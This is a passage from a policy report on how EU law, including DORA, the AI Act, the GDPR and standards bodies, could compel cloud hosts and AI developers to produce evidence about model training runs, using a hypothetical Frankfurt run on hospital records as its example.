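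These rights depend on bargaining. Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA* reports that financial companies must bring all their technology contracts into line with about 20 required clauses, but have a weak negotiating position with very large suppliers, particularly American ones. Banks want the Commission to write model contracts. Suppliers must pass the requirements on to their own subcontractors, and they face the same difficulty in doing so. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, developers who sell advanced models to financial companies will probably face similar demands.

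DORA's direct oversight applies only to suppliers that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate as critical. The authorities identify these suppliers using the registers of technology contracts that financial companies must keep, and published their first list, with 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025, according to PwC Legal (2026). AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on it. EIOPA, the insurance authority, says that one of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier, and a joint team assesses risks, carries out examinations and issues recommendations.

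The lead overseer can request information, investigate and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a host with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, the maximum is €100,000 a day, or about €18 million over six months.

This oversight had produced few visible results by late 2026. The three authorities (ESAs, 2025) planned the first examinations for 2026, and the banking authority (EBA, 2026) reports that continuous oversight has begun. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* found in July that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any of the 19. According to Alliancy, all 19 are under audit, and the audit of the French telecoms company Orange has already lasted a year, with no result expected before February 2027. Orange has reduced about 30 points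 of concern to nine, with a dedicated team and outside law firms.

There is no sign that DORA oversight has produced evidence about any individual workload. Orange's auditors examined how the whole company traces security flaws, raises alerts, governs itself and writes its contracts. Libnanews' *Banks* likewise describes the oversight as a review of a supplier's risk management. The overseers' powers probably let them obtain a job log, but their purpose is to keep financial services running, so they have little reason to request one for a model trained on hospital records. DORA is more useful as a precedent for a law on training evidence, because it shows that the EU can regulate a host directly when enough other companies depend on that host.

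### How a standard could become binding

The AI Act lets the Commission recognise a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, with the same presumption of compliance as for high-risk systems. But such a standard can only add detail to duties already in the Act. It could specify how to measure computing, or how to protect the machines behind a model with systemic risk, but it could not require every provider to train in the EU.

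Until such a standard exists, providers can rely on the general-purpose AI code of practice. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show another adequate way to comply. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed it. Adding rules on evidence to the code would probably be faster than having a standards body finish a new standard. Companies do not sign the code in their role as hosts, but model providers could promise to rent only from hosts that supply the common record.

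The Commission already controls part of the evidence's format. Under the implementing regulation, documents that companies send it in these proceedings must carry a qualified electronic signature, and the Commission treats a document as not received if it cannot verify the signature. In EU law, only a human being can make such a signature, so someone at the company would have to sign the package of machine-made attestations. The Commission can also decide how a provider shares information in real time, which would suit log roots that arrive every minute.

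Other laws can make a voluntary standard mandatory. German health law requires cloud hosts that process patient data for hospitals to hold a current audit report based on C5, a set of criteria written by the country's federal cybersecurity agency. If the hospitals in the example are German, the Frankfurt host would need one. C5 is vendor-neutral in that a public body decides what it contains. German lawmakers could require a training record in the same way.

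Licence conditions can work faster because a supplier can withhold the chips. The United States already makes customer checks a condition of some chip exports, and it could add location measurements or reports of chip-hours. But an American security agency would decide what evidence to require, and it might not be interested in who opened the patient files.

Demanding the evidence through procurement would require no new legal power. The hospitals could refuse to hand over their records unless the firm and the host agreed to produce the evidence, much as FedRAMP sets conditions for selling cloud services to US agencies. This would bind only companies that want the contract, and a large host might turn down a small group of hospitals.

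Vendors help write most of these standards. At CEN, national standards bodies send experts and vote on the final text. Many of the experts work for companies that will have to follow the standard, since those companies can pay for their time. EU law requires CEN to encourage small firms, consumers and trade unions to take part, but they have fewer people to send. Anyone can take part in the IETF, which decides by rough consensus rather than by vote. Employees of Intel, Microsoft and Huawei helped write RFC 9334, the IETF's description of remote attestation.

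Engineers at these companies know what their machines can record, and a standard written without them might require records that the machines can't produce. But a host's engineers also have a reason to argue that logging their own administrators' actions would be too expensive. It would be sensible for regulators to decide what the evidence must show, and for engineers from several competing companies to write the format.

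### Trade secrets and other tenants

Developers' best argument against disclosure is that a leak is permanent. A competitor who learned a developer's training settings could use them at once, and a fine would not take away that knowledge. Regulators can answer that the common record consists mostly of hashes and totals, and that only a few sampled segments need closer inspection.

The Commission's procedures give some protection to other companies' business secrets. A provider facing a fine gets the documents behind the preliminary findings with those secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the complete file, but must not share it with the provider. For three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider or a competitor. The Commission could therefore use a host's records against a provider without the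 provider's own engineers seeing every detail about the host.

Other tenants have a stronger objection, since accounting for every chip-hour would reveal the usage of companies that nobody suspects. Replacing names with code numbers would help, but in a building with five large tenants, an official could often guess which company each number referred to. A law would have to limit what the regulator may do with this information, for example by barring it from passing tenants' usage figures to the tax office.

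### Evidence under another country's law

If the Frankfurt host belongs to an American company, US courts may be able to obtain its records. Computer Weekly explains that the US CLOUD Act covers data in a company's "possession, custody, or control" even if it is stored abroad, and that a court can forbid the company from telling the customer. A company can challenge an order if the person concerned is not American and disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, such as the UK. The Act does not force a company to decrypt data when the company lacks the keys, so the hospitals would have some protection if they held the keys themselves. A separate US surveillance law can require a provider to give technical assistance, which might include a modified software update.

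In Europe, however, Article 48 of the GDPR generally bars recognition of a foreign court's order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it, so the host could face incompatible demands from two governments. The American argument for orders that reach data abroad is that criminals could otherwise hide evidence by choosing a foreign server. A German regulator would make much the same argument if the firm kept its logs in Singapore.

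European supervisors have limited reach abroad even under DORA. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Under an agreement with British regulators, EU supervisors can visit a critical supplier's premises in the UK only if the supplier consents and the British authorities do not object, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. They typically give three to six weeks' notice, so a 30-day training run could be over before they arrived.

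Other countries are stricter. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A regulator can avoid part of the problem by collecting hashes and location replies while a run is under way, before any dispute. If the host later withheld the files behind the hashes, the regulator would at least know what was missing.

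### False evidence and the cost of producing it

A host's signature is more credible if the host is financially liable for signing false records. Cloud contracts commonly cap the host's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. At $2 per chip-hour, the Frankfurt invoice would be $1.44 million, while the firm could be fined up to €15 million for a negligent answer based on the host's records.

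Hosts would object that unlimited liability for a faulty log might make them refuse to sign anything, or charge much more. A reasonable rule would hold each company liable for what it controls: the host for its records of chip-hours and administrator logins, the firm for its list of datasets, and the chip maker for the security of its signing keys. Even then, a chip maker could argue that it should not pay for a break-in that reasonable precautions would not have stopped.

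The cost of evidence falls hardest on small hosts. Suppose that producing the record costs $500,000 a year whatever a host's size, and that hosts rent out 80% of their chips at $2 per chip per hour. A host with 10,000 chips would earn about $140 million a year and spend 0.4% of it on evidence. A host with 500 chips would earn about $7 million and spend 7%, which could drive hosts of that size out of the business and leave the market to the largest clouds.

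Exempting small hosts would create a loophole, because a developer could spread a training run over several of them. A lighter duty would be better. Small hosts could report their customers and chip-hours, which they already record for billing, and supply the rest of the evidence only when a regulator selects a run for inspection.

Existing laws divide the costs differently. The ESAs began collecting oversight fees from critical suppliers in 2026, and a supplier must pay €50,000 to apply for critical status, according to EIOPA. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can recover all its supervision and enforcement costs from an operator that broke the rules. Charging only offenders would not pay for routine checks on companies that turn out to be honest, though it seems fair.

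A rule requiring hardware attestation would also favour the companies that already sell it. Nvidia could gain sales from hosts that had to replace older chips, and a new chip maker would have to build its own attestation system before it could compete. Nvidia could fairly reply that it spent money on a security feature regulators want, and that chip makers have little reason to develop such features if nobody requires them.

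Under World Trade Organization rules, countries should, where appropriate, base technical regulations on a product's performance instead of its design. A regulator could apply this principle as a compromise, requiring evidence the host cannot alter and accepting it from any chip maker that publishes a way to check it. Hosts with older chips could offer more re-runs and inspections instead. They would pay more for each run but would not have to replace working machines.

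### What would need new legislation

The table applies existing EU law to the evidence about the Frankfurt run.

| Evidence | Who can demand it now | What a new law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's documents, bills and tenant logs | The Commission, if the model is general-purpose; a privacy authority, because the run used patient records | Little |
| The host's log of its own administrators | A privacy authority, if the host kept such a log | A power for the AI Office over hosts |
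| Entries that nobody logged | Nobody | A duty to log runs from the start |
| Signed location replies | Nobody has a clear general power | A duty on hosts to let chips answer a regulator's landmark |
| Chip-hours of every tenant | Nobody has a general power | A power to check whole facilities, with limits on using the results |
| Machines in Singapore | Nobody in the EU can inspect them without Singapore's cooperation | An agreement with Singapore |

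Privacy authorities can fill some of these gaps case by case. If an authority found that poor logging had left the patient records insecure, it could order the firm or the host to keep better logs, but it could not impose that requirement on every training run in Europe.

Legislators would also have to decide how long hosts must keep the evidence. The Commission has five years after a false answer to fine the provider. Each formal request restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court. The AI Act does not require hosts to keep tenants' job logs for that long. Article 75a lets the AI Office order an operator to retain data, but a host that only rents out chips is not an operator. An order also cannot recover deleted entries.

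A common record would also need rules for how authorities share it. The AI Office can use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. If its inspectors found evidence that the firm had misused patient records, a privacy authority might have to collect the same files again for its own case. Legislators could let authorities share the hashes and totals freely but require a separate request for the files behind them.
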